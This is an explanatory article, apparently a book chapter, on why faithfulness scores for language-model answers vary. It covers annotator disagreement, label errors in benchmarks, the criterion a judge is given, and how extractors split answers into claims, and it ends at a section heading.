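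The benchmark's two annotators were both graduate students in language processing, so the 9% reflects one pair's judgment of what a source leaves out. The benchmark also covers only summaries, and *Averaging Bias* (2026) shows why sentence labels may not transfer easily to other kinds of text. For that paper, an annotator relabelled 25 texts from each of four benchmarks. In three of them, the annotator marked 2% to 11% of the sentences as unclear or as fragments. In the fourth, which mixes claims, answers to questions and the outputs of retrieval systems, the figure was 54%, because the sentence-splitting program often broke the texts into pieces that made no checkable claim.

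### Benign and questionable hallucinations

FaithBench had already labeled cases between faithful and clearly hallucinated, but its categories depend on the reader's reaction. Bao and colleagues call unsupported content "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. They call it "questionable" if people may classify it differently, and "unwanted" if it is clearly a hallucination and not benign. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked passages in 660 summaries by ten models. Each summary then took the most severe label of any passage in it.

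Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were added to the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable was also included as a separate class. These figures come after a second round in which annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

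Part of the difficulty is that "benign" combines a fact about the source with a guess about the reader. One article describes the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators accepted this as consistent, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it as out-dependent because a reader has to look up which year was the 46th. The FaithBench pilot also ran into the green-jacket problem, because many sports articles used European terms that the annotators didn't know. Bao and colleagues removed such articles, which made the labels cleaner but also removed some of the cases in which readers' knowledge differs most.

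The models' rankings changed when questionable and benign hallucinations were counted along with unwanted ones. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, and it ranked fourth of ten. When all three types counted, the figure was 84% and it tied for seventh. Phi-3-mini rose from seventh to fifth, and GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook GPT-4o for first place. The stricter count lowers the rank of a model that often adds true background information, even if readers like the additions.

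Bao and colleagues chose cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary summaries. Some detectors must be wrong in such cases, which helps explain why the best one they tested reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 71.9% on FaithBench for a 7-billion-parameter judge with a different prompting method.

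### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

A metric can also look worse than it is because the labels it is tested against are wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) audited 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, each consisting of a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models checked every item. Where at least one model disagreed with the human label, three other model judges examined its reasoning, and all three found it sound on 344 items. Two people then read each of these items and found that the original label was wrong in 117, the item was ambiguous in 159, and the model was mistaken in 68.

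The annotators' first readings agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 items, and they needed a second round to separate mistakes from real disagreements. Of the ambiguous items, 37.7% had incomplete or indirect information in the document, 29.6% had wording with several meanings, 20.1% required outside knowledge, and 10.1% depended on rounding or precision. In one case requiring outside knowledge, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club, Manchester United. A person who didn't know the nickname could reasonably reject the statement.

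Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85.3% of the cleaned items but on 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

The audit has its own bias, because human readers saw an item only if a language model had disputed its label. The audit could not find errors that people and models shared, so the cleaning is likely to favour models that resemble the four checkers, even though Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking. The corrections also went mostly one way, with items labelled "not supported" falling from 869 to 693 and items labelled "supported" rising from 872 to 897. VariErr's annotators, by contrast, withdrew their entailment labels far more often than their neutral ones. Models that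 know a great deal may dispute strict labels more readily than lenient ones, which would explain the difference.

Seo and colleagues warn against treating the 16% of wrong or ambiguous items as an error rate for the original benchmarks, because before the audit they had balanced the labels and used a model to filter out about 42% of the statements as unclear. The figure still shows that a difference of a few points between two metrics can come from the labels.

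### Four reasons why checkers disagree

Some disagreement remains even when annotators have fixed evidence and a clear task. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) present *VERISCORE*, a factuality metric that extracts only verifiable claims. They had three annotators judge the same 50 claims against web search results. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, and two of the three agreed on another 14% (Fleiss' kappa = 0.73).

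The researchers traced the nine disputed claims to four sources:

| Source of disagreement | Claim | What divided the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism | One annotator accepted a page about a different writer, Guillermo Sucre |
| Ambiguous wording or reference | Parents can choose traits such as eye colour | The evidence reads "could", and one annotator held out for "can" |
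| Long, complex claim | Chuck Norris's 1968 victory "solidified his reputation" as one of the best martial artists | The parts depend on each other, so splitting the claim further is difficult |
| Indirect evidence | Disposal of radioactive waste aims to ensure public health | The evidence mentions protecting the general population from releases |

Only the first of these causes is carelessness. The waste example resembles the green jacket example, since the annotator has to supply the link between protection from releases and public health. Most of this should also apply to supplied documents, because the annotators judged claims against a fixed set of texts. Mix-ups between people with the same name may be rarer with supplied documents, since search results come from many unrelated pages. The study has only nine disputed claims, so it can show that these causes exist but not how common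 each one is.

### When the question to the judge changes

All of these disputes concern where support by the source ends. A judge can also apply a different criterion altogether, factual correctness, without the developer noticing. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this changes the verdicts. They used 900 answers by three small models to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer such as "Paris". For an answer $a$ with claims $c$ and a reference $R$, they define two labels, where 1 means that the answer contains a hallucination:

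$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbb{I}[\exists c : R \nvDash c]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbb{I}[\exists c : R \vDash \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and false})]$$

An answer is labeled unfaithful if it makes even one claim that the reference doesn't support. It is labeled nonfactual only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. The two labels differ when a correct answer adds something true that the reference lacks.

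The researchers gave the same 900 answers to GPT-5-mini with four prompts, combining each criterion with a short and a structured wording.

| What changed in the prompt | What stayed the same | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, from faithfulness to factual correctness | Short wording | 29.6% |
| Criterion, from faithfulness to factual correctness | Structured wording | 34.2% |
| Wording, from short to structured | Factual criterion | 4.3% |
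| Wording, from short to structured | Faithfulness criterion | 9.9% |

The criterion therefore mattered far more than the phrasing. True statements added to the answers explain much of the difference. In a follow-up test, the researchers shortened 138 answers that two people had judged factually correct, keeping only the core of each. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers as hallucinated but only 23.2% of the shortened ones.

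Valjakka and colleagues count these flags as errors because their benchmark tests factual correctness, but they stress that source support is often the right target for summaries and retrieval systems. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to those settings, because a source document covers much of what an answer adds, while a reference of a few words covers almost none of it. VeriGray's 9% is a better guide for summaries because out-dependent sentences are the ones that a strict faithfulness criterion rejects and a factual criterion accepts.

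More worrying for grounded generation, individual judges given the same written criterion seem to have applied different standards. The short faithfulness prompt told judges to treat the reference as the truth and not to use outside knowledge. From the reported error counts, GPT-5.4 flagged about 86% of the 900 answers under this prompt and Claude Opus 4.7 about 49%, while people had found factual errors in 45%. Claude Opus 4.7 was much closer to the human rate, but probably because it accepted many true claims that were not in the reference, despite the instruction. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so their study cannot settle which judge followed the prompt better.

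### Ten claims and an unstated rule

Suppose the library system gives a longer answer with ten claims. Readers agree that the source supports seven of them and doesn't support an eighth, the 60 seats. They dispute the other two: the Sunday opening, which the notice only suggests, and the claim that the library opened between the two world wars, which follows from the date 1931 only for a reader who knows when the wars took place.

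| Rule for support | Opened between the wars | Open on Sundays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the source strictly entails | Rejected | Rejected | 0.7 |
| Common knowledge allowed | Accepted | Rejected | 0.8 |
| Suggested conclusions allowed | Rejected | Accepted | 0.8 |
| Both allowed | Accepted | Accepted | 0.9 |

If readers agree that the source supports $s$ of $n$ claims and dispute $d$ others, the score can lie anywhere between $s/n$ and $(s+d)/n$. Each row of the table is a defensible policy, but a report that gives only a faithfulness score of 0.8 doesn't show which policy the judge applied, or whether it applied the same one throughout.

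A second system that gives an answer with eight clearly supported claims and two clearly unsupported ones scores 0.8 under every rule. It beats the first system under the strict rule and loses to it under the most lenient one. Testing on more answers would not resolve this if the first system keeps producing disputed claims at the same rate, because the choice of rule shifts all of that system's scores in the same direction.

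### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to extend the strict written rule to outside knowledge, so that a claim is unsupported if a reader must bring any fact from elsewhere. This fits the definition of faithfulness and would have settled the world-war claim, the green jacket and the Booker Prize year. It would not resolve ambiguous wording, and annotators would still have to decide where knowledge of the language ends and outside knowledge begins. Seo and colleagues class the fact that H₂O stands for water as outside knowledge, while an annotator following VeriGray could treat it as vocabulary, so guidelines would need a list of such cases.

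Counting outside knowledge as unfaithful also penalises additions that help people. If the source says only that a golfer "wore a green jacket", a reader new to golf would find "won the Masters" more helpful. Judges also differ in how closely they follow an instruction to ignore outside knowledge, so a developer has to test the chosen judge on examples that include a true statement missing from the source.

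With a third label, a developer could report, for example, that 7% of claims were fabricated and 9% were true but absent from the source, and decide separately whether the second figure matters. A hospital might want it close to zero, while a travel site might accept a higher figure. The third label is hard to assign, however. VeriGray's annotators had to find and cite a web page for each out-dependent sentence, and current judges miss most of this class, so an automatic third label would undercount it. The reported number also still depends on whether the third class counts as a pass.

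Reporting a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for the library answer avoids that decision, but at least two readers or two judges with different standards must first identify the disputed claims. Seo and colleagues report about four minutes of annotation per item on difficult material, so one reader would need some 40 minutes for a ten-claim answer. Two judge models would be faster, but they may both rely on the same outside knowledge, such as what a green jacket means, and so miss a disputed claim. Ranges also overlap, so many pairs of systems would have no clear winner. That may be an accurate result, but a leaderboard needs an order and a training procedure needs a single reward, so someone will still have to choose a rule.

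## Splitting an answer into claims

Two developers who agree on what counts as support can still compute different faithfulness scores for the same answer, because the score also depends on how the extractor splits the answer into claims. An answer has no fixed number of claims, and a different extractor prompt can produce half as many.

### What counts as one claim

Wanner and colleagues illustrate the choice with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Suppose the source calls Babbage an English mathematician and philosopher, and the judge makes no mistakes.

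| Claims the extractor lists | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage was a French mathematician; Babbage was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Babbage was a mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| The same four, and Babbage was a person | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Only that Babbage was a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| The first four, and that he was an engineer and a dancer | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

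The last two lists are faulty because one leaves out most of the sentence and the other adds professions the sentence doesn't mention. The first three contain only what the sentence states or implies, yet their scores range from 0 to 0.6.

Even a strict definition of a claim may not single out one list. Wanner and colleagues draw on the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1918 that all other facts are composed of atomic facts, in which an individual has a property or stands in a relation to another individual. Russell meant a state of the world, whereas language researchers use "atomic fact" for the sentence that describes it. His definition excludes the coarse list, because "French mathematician" combines two properties. But being a person is also a property, so it is unclear whether the list should include it. Wanner and colleagues require the sentence to claim each item, and readers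 could disagree about whether calling someone a mathematician also claims that he is a person.

For events, they add a method that descends from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He proposed in 1967 that a sentence about an action refers to an event, and later "neo-Davidsonian" work breaks such a sentence into statements that each give one property of the event or one relation to it. One of the test sentences, written by GPT-4, reports that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California. Leaving out the state, its analysis would be

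$$\exists e\,[\text{death}(e) \land \text{of}(e, \text{Hitchcock}) \land \text{on}(e, \text{April 29, 1980}) \land \text{in}(e, \text{Bel-Air})]$$

or, in words, that there was a death, that it was Hitchcock's, and that it happened on that date and in that place. An extractor could turn this into three claims: Hitchcock died, he died on April 29, 1980, and he died in Bel-Air. It could also divide the date into day, month and year. None of the extractors that Wanner and colleagues tested divided the date, and none listed the death by itself. This matters when an answer gets both the date and the place wrong. It scores 1 of 3 if the death is a separate claim and 0 of 2 if it isn't.

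*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Russell and defines an atomic claim as "an indivisible minimal fact" about an individual or a relationship between individuals. It also requires the claim to keep the original meaning, make sense without its context, and be worth verifying, which excludes common sense and opinion. The last condition would remove "Babbage was a person". Making a claim minimal can conflict with the other two conditions. If an answer contains "The reading room has 40 seats on weekdays", splitting it into "The reading room has 40 seats" and "This applies on weekdays" gives a first claim that loses part of the meaning and a second that makes no sense alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the builders of an earlier fact-checking benchmark also found "atomic" hard to define and reached no firm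 conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues had annotators apply their definition to 500 Chinese answers written from web pages, then compared the resulting 4,956 claims with those extracted by seven language models. Even with three worked examples in the prompt, the best model had an F1 score of only 20.6 out of 100 for exact matches. F1 combines the share of a model's claims that matched a human claim with the share of human claims the model found. A model trained on 350 of the answers reached 41.1, or 65.7 when close paraphrases counted as matches. These were small models from 2024, and a text can be split in more than one acceptable way, so the low scores reflect both the models' mistakes and acceptable differences from the human lists.

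### The same biographies under different extractors

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the splitting method affects a score. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had released with FActScore, which cover 500 people and were written by each of 12 language models. They split the same texts in six ways and computed FActScore each time with the same judge, using Wikipedia as evidence. Five of the methods were prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The sixth used PredPatt, a program that extracts statements from a sentence's grammatical structure, and the same language model then rewrote the fragments as sentences.

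| Extractor | Claims per biography | Claims that their own sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples split by Russell's and the neo-Davidsonian method | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Prompt asking for as many claims as possible | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
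| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The longest list of claims is more than twice as long as the shortest, yet both give an average FActScore of 33.0%. Finer splitting seems to add supported and unsupported claims in similar proportions across 6,000 biographies.

Individual models' scores varied more than the average did. Across the five prompts, GPT-4's score ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%, and that of Alpaca 13B, a smaller open model, from 35.1% to 40.8%. GPT-4 came first with every prompt but third with PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. InstructGPT was 3.3 points behind Alpaca 65B with FActScore's prompt and 0.4 points ahead with WiCE's. FActScore's penalty for short texts, which the usual faithfulness fraction lacks, may explain part of this last reversal, since the WiCE prompt produced an average of only about 11 claims per Alpaca 65B biography.

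Scores are low with PredPatt partly because it produces claims that the biographies don't make. It turned "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wikipedia is unlikely to support such claims, and each unsupported claim lowers the score of the model that wrote the biography.

### DecompScore and its weakness

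To compare extractors, Wanner and colleagues devised DecompScore, which counts the claims that their own sentence supports. For an extractor $D$ and a set of texts $Y$,

$$\text{DecompScore}(D) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\;\sum_{a \in D(y)} \mathbb{I}[s_a \text{ supports } a]$$

where $D(y)$ is the list of claims for text $y$, and $s_a$ is the sentence from which the extractor took claim $a$. A language model decides whether the sentence supports the claim, and no outside evidence comes into it. The values are in the third column of the table above. Wanner and colleagues prefer the extractor with the highest value, especially if a reading of its output also shows fine, complete splitting. That was their own prompt, at 42.3.

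Invented claims add nothing to the count, but the measure rewards longer lists. Adding "Babbage was a person" would raise the DecompScore of the Babbage sentence from 4 to 5, because the sentence supports that claim. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that an extractor could also inflate the count by paraphrasing one claim repeatedly, and that the measure does not check whether the list is complete.

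Huang's alternative has three parts. Completeness is the probability that the claims together entail the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the text entails. The third part, semantic entropy, measures how varied the claims are. An entailment model puts two claims in the same cluster if either entails the other, and then

$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of the claims in cluster $C$. The four fine claims about Babbage form four clusters, so $H$ is 1.39 with natural logarithms. Adding a paraphrase of one of them lowers it to 1.33. Applied literally, the rule treats a trivial claim much more harshly. All four claims entail "Babbage was a person", so adding it would merge all five into one cluster and reduce $H$ to 0. And because $H$ rises with every further distinct claim, it discourages repetition but doesn't determine when to stop splitting.

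DecompScore is more useful as a filter. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every claim that isn't supported by the sentence it was extracted from. This raised the average FActScore for all the extractors, but the gap between the highest and lowest of the five prompts stayed at about 2.4 points. Invented claims therefore don't explain why scores differ between prompts.

With the prompt that split texts most finely, the filter removed less than 3% of ChatGPT's claims but raised the model's score from 48.2% to 55.8%. Removing the same number of claims evenly across the biographies could have raised it by little more than one percentage point. Most of the removed claims therefore probably came from a few short texts, such as the refusals in the dataset, in which a model apologises for having no information about the person.

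### Missing claims and lost context

If the extractor misses a claim, the score can rise even though the answer hasn't changed. If it misses the 60 seats in the library answer, the two remaining claims pass and the score rises from 0.67 to 1.0. No filter can detect the omission, because filters check only the extracted claims. A developer has to compare those claims with the answer, by hand or with a test like Huang's completeness.

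A claim can lose the context needed to check it when it is separated from the answer. "It has 60 seats" may be copied accurately from an answer, but a judge can't check it without knowing what "it" refers to. Replacing the pronoun is not always enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which claims that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A page about another person of the same name could seem to confirm the claim, so the claim has to identify which Ann Jansson it concerns.

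Gunjal and Durrett set two criteria for such rewriting and call a claim that meets both a molecular fact. The first, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim to mean by itself what the original meant in its context. The second, minimality, requires it to add as little as possible. Among the set $M$ of rewrites that meet the first criterion, the extractor should choose

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

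where $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is a good choice. Adding her date of birth and her club would also identify her, but few of the pages that could confirm a medal would mention those details as well.

The researchers tested how often added context does harm, using 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. They split the answers into atomic facts and had a language model add context with either a restrained prompt or a looser one. When an expanded claim contained at least two facts, a model wrote an article that supported everything in the answer except one of the added facts. A checker accepted the short claim but rejected the expanded one for 3.9% of all claims under the restrained prompt and 13.4% under the looser one. The researchers read these cases and judged that 44% and 73% of them, respectively, contained unnecessary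 detail, which is about 2% and 10% of all claims. At the average of about 6%, an answer with 15 claims would have a 60% chance of containing at least one such claim if the cases were independent.

Mix-ups between namesakes should be less common when the source is a few supplied documents, but adding too much detail to claims can do more harm there. Suppose a visitor asks about the Harrow Street library in Leeds and the extractor adds "in Leeds" to every claim. If the supplied notice never mentions the city, a strict judge could reject them all.

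### Hedges and qualifiers

Splitting can also remove words that limit a claim, which can raise or lower the score. If the answer is "The library is probably open on Sundays," a claim without "probably" is stronger than the answer and more likely to fail. If the answer is "The reading room has 40 seats on weekdays," dropping "on weekdays" removes a detail that the notice doesn't support, so the claim passes.

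Before splitting anything, the extractor in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) identifies the relations that the claims must preserve, such as who made a statement, what caused an event, or whether the sentence contains a negation. Training also rewards it for keeping the necessary qualifiers. These make each claim longer, however, and one wrong detail then fails the whole claim.

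*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps qualifiers attached to a claim but scores them separately. Its extractor writes each claim as a base triple of subject, relation and object, and adds qualifiers where the claim needs them. For example, the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, becomes the triple (France, population, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The judge receives all three parts together and marks the words that the evidence doesn't support. A program then matches those words to the parts, counts any repeated part only once, and computes the share of supported parts. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2 of 3, whereas it would score 0 of 1 if the extractor kept it as a single sentence.

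On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, this score differed from the human score by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.2 points when a wrong qualifier caused the whole claim to be rejected. This gain doesn't by itself show that small parts are the better unit, because the human score is itself the share of supported atomic facts, and a method that counts small parts will tend to come closer to it regardless. Partial credit can also mislead. If the source states that a medicine is safe for adults and the answer states that it is safe for children, separate scoring could credit the answer for "The medicine is safe" and reject only the qualifier.

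### Sentences with nothing to check

Answers also contain advice, opinions and pleasantries. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues annotated, 423 of 2,907 sentences (15%) were not factual statements, including 258 opinions and 64 instructions. An extractor that turns such sentences into claims will usually lower the score, since a source rarely supports a sentence like "Enjoy your visit".

VeriScore avoids this by extracting only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the modifiers, such as time and place, needed to identify it in the real world. The prompt excludes advice, fiction and subjective opinion. It also includes up to three sentences before the one being split and one sentence after it, so that the extractor can replace pronouns during extraction. SAFE, an earlier extension of FActScore to other subjects,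 first splits everything, then repairs vague references and removes irrelevant claims in two further steps.

Three annotators compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. They found that SAFE extracted trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", and overlapping ones. It split a single statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. SAFE also deleted some verifiable claims when removing irrelevant ones. VeriScore was much more selective, extracting an average of 0.03 claims per sentence from creative stories and 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books.

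VeriScore checks claims against web search results, and its rule of extracting only verifiable claims needs to change for grounded generation. An opinion may be impossible to verify against the world but easy to check against a document. If a summary adds that the library is the best place in town to study, a reader may take this as the notice's recommendation. An extractor following VeriScore's rule would skip the sentence, so the addition would not affect the score. The extractor can reasonably leave out advice and greetings, but it should keep opinions that the answer presents as the source's.

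### Corrections that hide an error

An extractor can also correct a mistake in the answer before the judge sees it. Huang describes a biography with the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor writes the correct date into the claim, the judge accepts a statement that the biography doesn't contain. Huang gives this as an illustration and doesn't measure how often it happens. It is plausible because the extractor is a language model that may have learned the correct date in training and could use it when rewriting the sentence.

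The risk that an extractor corrects the answer probably depends on the subject. No model is likely to know how many seats a small library has, so it is unlikely to correct 60 to 40. For a famous person, a more knowledgeable extractor might make more corrections. Corrections could also lower a faithfulness score unfairly. If the source contains an outdated figure and the answer repeats it, an extractor that updates the figure creates a claim the source doesn't support.

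The filter that Wanner and colleagues recommend discards the corrected claim, because the original sentence doesn't support it, but doesn't restore the answer's original, incorrect claim. If an extractor changed the library's 60 seats to 40, the answer would score 3 of 3 without the filter and 2 of 2 with it, when it should score 2 of 3.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, try to prevent such corrections with a prompt they call copy-faithful. Their system, HallDetect, checks answers against supplied documents, and its extractor must copy each claim word for word from the answer. A simple program can then confirm that every word of a claim occurs in the answer. But copied claims keep their pronouns, and the researchers report that the main weakness of their pipeline is pronouns separated from the names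 they refer to, which lead the judge to find contradictions that aren't there. They didn't test the copying rule separately from the rest of the system, so its effect on hidden corrections is unknown. One possible compromise is for the extractor to replace only pronouns and mark each replacement.

### How accurate current extractors are

Recent checks have found few errors by extractors, though the evidence so far might suggest that they are often wrong. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split model-written biographies and answers about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. Two of the researchers then read 410 claims from 15 of the answers. They found that 409 were faithful to the answer and 13 needed context to be understood. The model had left out three claims.

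These errors add up to about one per answer. The answers averaged 27 claims, so one changed verdict would move the score by 3.7 points. Many of the errors would not change a verdict. The sample is small, and biographies and lists of facts are among the easiest texts to split. Liu and colleagues found more errors in harder texts. They used a large 2026 model, Qwen3.5-397B, to split 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as psychology and virology, and a second model to check whether the answer entailed each claim. The share of claims entailed was 98.1% for TriQua, 95.7% for VeriScore's method and 90.6% for RefChecker, which uses only triples. On the biographies, all three exceeded 99%.

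None of these checks tests whether the claims are the right size. The coarse and fine lists about Babbage would both pass, because the sentence entails every claim on them and neither list leaves anything out, but the coarse list gives a score of 0 and the fine list gives 0.5.

### How much the list still varies

Even with current models, the number of claims extracted from an answer still depends heavily on the extraction method. From the 200 GPT-4 answers, the same model extracted 5,198 claims with RefChecker's method (about 26 per answer), 10,686 with VeriScore's (about 53) and 10,032 with TriQua's (about 50). On the 157 biographies, the three methods differed by only about 10%, so tests on biographies, which much of the research uses, understate this variation.

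Liu and colleagues did not report factuality scores for the 200 answers, but the way an answer is split can change its score. If an answer contains five false statements and each method lists each of them once, the answer scores 0.81 with a list of 26 claims and 0.91 with a list of 53. The difference shrinks if the longer list also splits the false statements, as seems to have happened on average in the biographies that Wanner and colleagues tested.

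Smaller extractors vary even more. Magomere and colleagues used two prompts to have Llama 3.1 8B extract claims from the same individual sentences, taken from biographies written by PerplexityAI. FActScore's prompt produced 10.8 claims per sentence and VeriScore's produced 2.5. Across six test settings, including long answers from the web, the two prompts averaged 22.9 and 8.3 claims per text. A third method, which splits a text only when doing so makes the judge more confident, averaged 1.7.

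An extractor may return a different list each time it runs, even with the same prompt, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Wanner and colleagues ran their extractors with such a random setting. When they cut the number of worked examples in FActScore's prompt from eight to two, the average score changed by only 0.06 points, and the largest change for any of the 12 models was 1.6 points. These differences reflect both the shorter prompt and the randomness of two separate runs, so randomness alone probably moves an average over 500 texts by no more than a point or two.

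Replacing the extractor model seems to have a larger effect, but most of it probably comes from how the extractors handle refusals. When Wanner and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of the InstructGPT model that Min and colleagues had used, ChatGPT's score was 52.2% instead of 60.4%. After the filter removed claims not supported by the sentences they came from, the score was 59.9%, so the two models may split real biographies in much the same way.

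The score of a single short answer is less stable than these averages. If a second run extracts one more trivial claim, the library answer's score rises from 0.67 to 0.75. A developer can measure this variation by extracting claims from the same answers several times, scoring them with the same judge, and comparing the spread in scores with the difference between the systems under test. When only the judge changes, reusing one saved list of claims removes this variation.

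Magomere and colleagues argue that the best claim size depends on the judge, because a judge may do well on claims of one size and badly on others. They therefore train their extractor partly on whether the judge reaches the right verdict on its claims. This extractor averaged 8.1 claims per text. If they are right, a developer who switches to a new judge may also need to change the extractor, and the old and new scores would then differ in both numerator and denominator.

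## Checking claims one at a time or judging the whole answer

A developer who can't settle on a claim extractor could instead give the judge the source and the complete answer and ask for a single verdict or rating. This whole-answer judging, which papers call holistic judging, takes one model call, and its result doesn't depend on how many claims an extractor lists. Splitting the answer into claims is therefore worthwhile only if it has some advantage over judging the whole answer.

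### The case for splitting

Short claims should be easier to judge. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from an interview transcript. One speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labour problems, and another replies that weather is a fair excuse but labour is within the airlines' control. A summary states that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The sentence contains four claims, and one, that experts disagree about the weather, is unsupported. A judge that reads the sentence as a whole could easily miss this because the other three claims are right.

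Checking claims one at a time also shows where the errors are and gives partial credit, as Wanner and colleagues point out. An answer with one wrong claim out of 20 scores 0.95, whereas with a single yes-or-no verdict it fails, just like an answer that is wrong throughout.

A developer can recover some of this with whole-answer judging by asking the judge to list the mistakes it finds or rate the answer on a scale. Splitting also requires many checks. Tang and colleagues calculate that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

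### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

An early test found almost no benefit from splitting sentences into separate facts. Tang and colleagues combined ten datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a statement. Language models had written most of the statements. The researchers ran each judge on whole sentences, then split the sentences into facts, usually two to four, and counted a sentence as supported only if the judge accepted every fact. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 75.3% on whole sentences and 75.6% on split ones. Among seven smaller, specialised judges, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting multiplied the time and cost of checking by two to four, and the researchers advised against it until it clearly improved accuracy.

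One reason may be that each extra verdict adds a chance of error. If a judge accepts 95% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it accepts all four facts of a fully supported sentence only 81% of the time. The test compared split sentences with whole sentences, so it doesn't show how well the same judges would do on an answer of several paragraphs.

More recent experiments with a weaker judge gave a different result. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained further to recognise entailment. They tested it on five public fact-checking datasets with and without splitting. Their splitting method, also called CREDENCE, checks the list of claims for lost names, dates and numbers, for duplicates, and for claims that still contain two statements, then repairs the list. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent.

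| Dataset | No splitting | FActScore-style splitting | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| CovidFact | 69.1 | 49.4 | 71.2 |

CREDENCE helped on all five datasets, though very little on FEVER, whose claims are mostly simple. FActScore-style splitting did worse than no splitting on three of the five. Tran and colleagues attribute this to claims that lose information, such as one that dropped the "1,000" from "1,000 years" and another that turned what people "said they thought" into a plain belief.

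The large gain on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, fits the argument that short claims are easier to check. One pair of examples describes a gene variant that increases two harmful processes in nerve cells. The variant is described as "delaying" the cells' degeneration in the true version and "causing" it in the false one. The judge accepted both versions when given the whole sentence, but rejected only the false version when it checked three separate claims.

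The gain also depends on how the researchers combined the verdicts. They describe one rule in which the majority of verdicts decides and another in which a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. They presumably used the second, since the majority rule would have accepted the false version in the example, where two of the three parts are supported. The second rule makes rejection more likely, which helps on SciFact because 124 of its 188 claims are false. A judge that rejected everything would score 66%, better than the 54% without splitting. CREDENCE's 80% is well above 66%, but part of the 26-point gain may come from stricter verdicts instead of better reading.

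Differences between judges could explain why results vary so much. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of the trade-offs by Hu, Long and Wang, which found that splitting helps weaker judges more than stronger ones because it gives them simpler claims. This fits the results for GPT-4, which gained almost nothing from splitting in 2024, and for the 8-billion-parameter judge, which gained a lot on complex claims.

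### Judges that prefer a particular claim size

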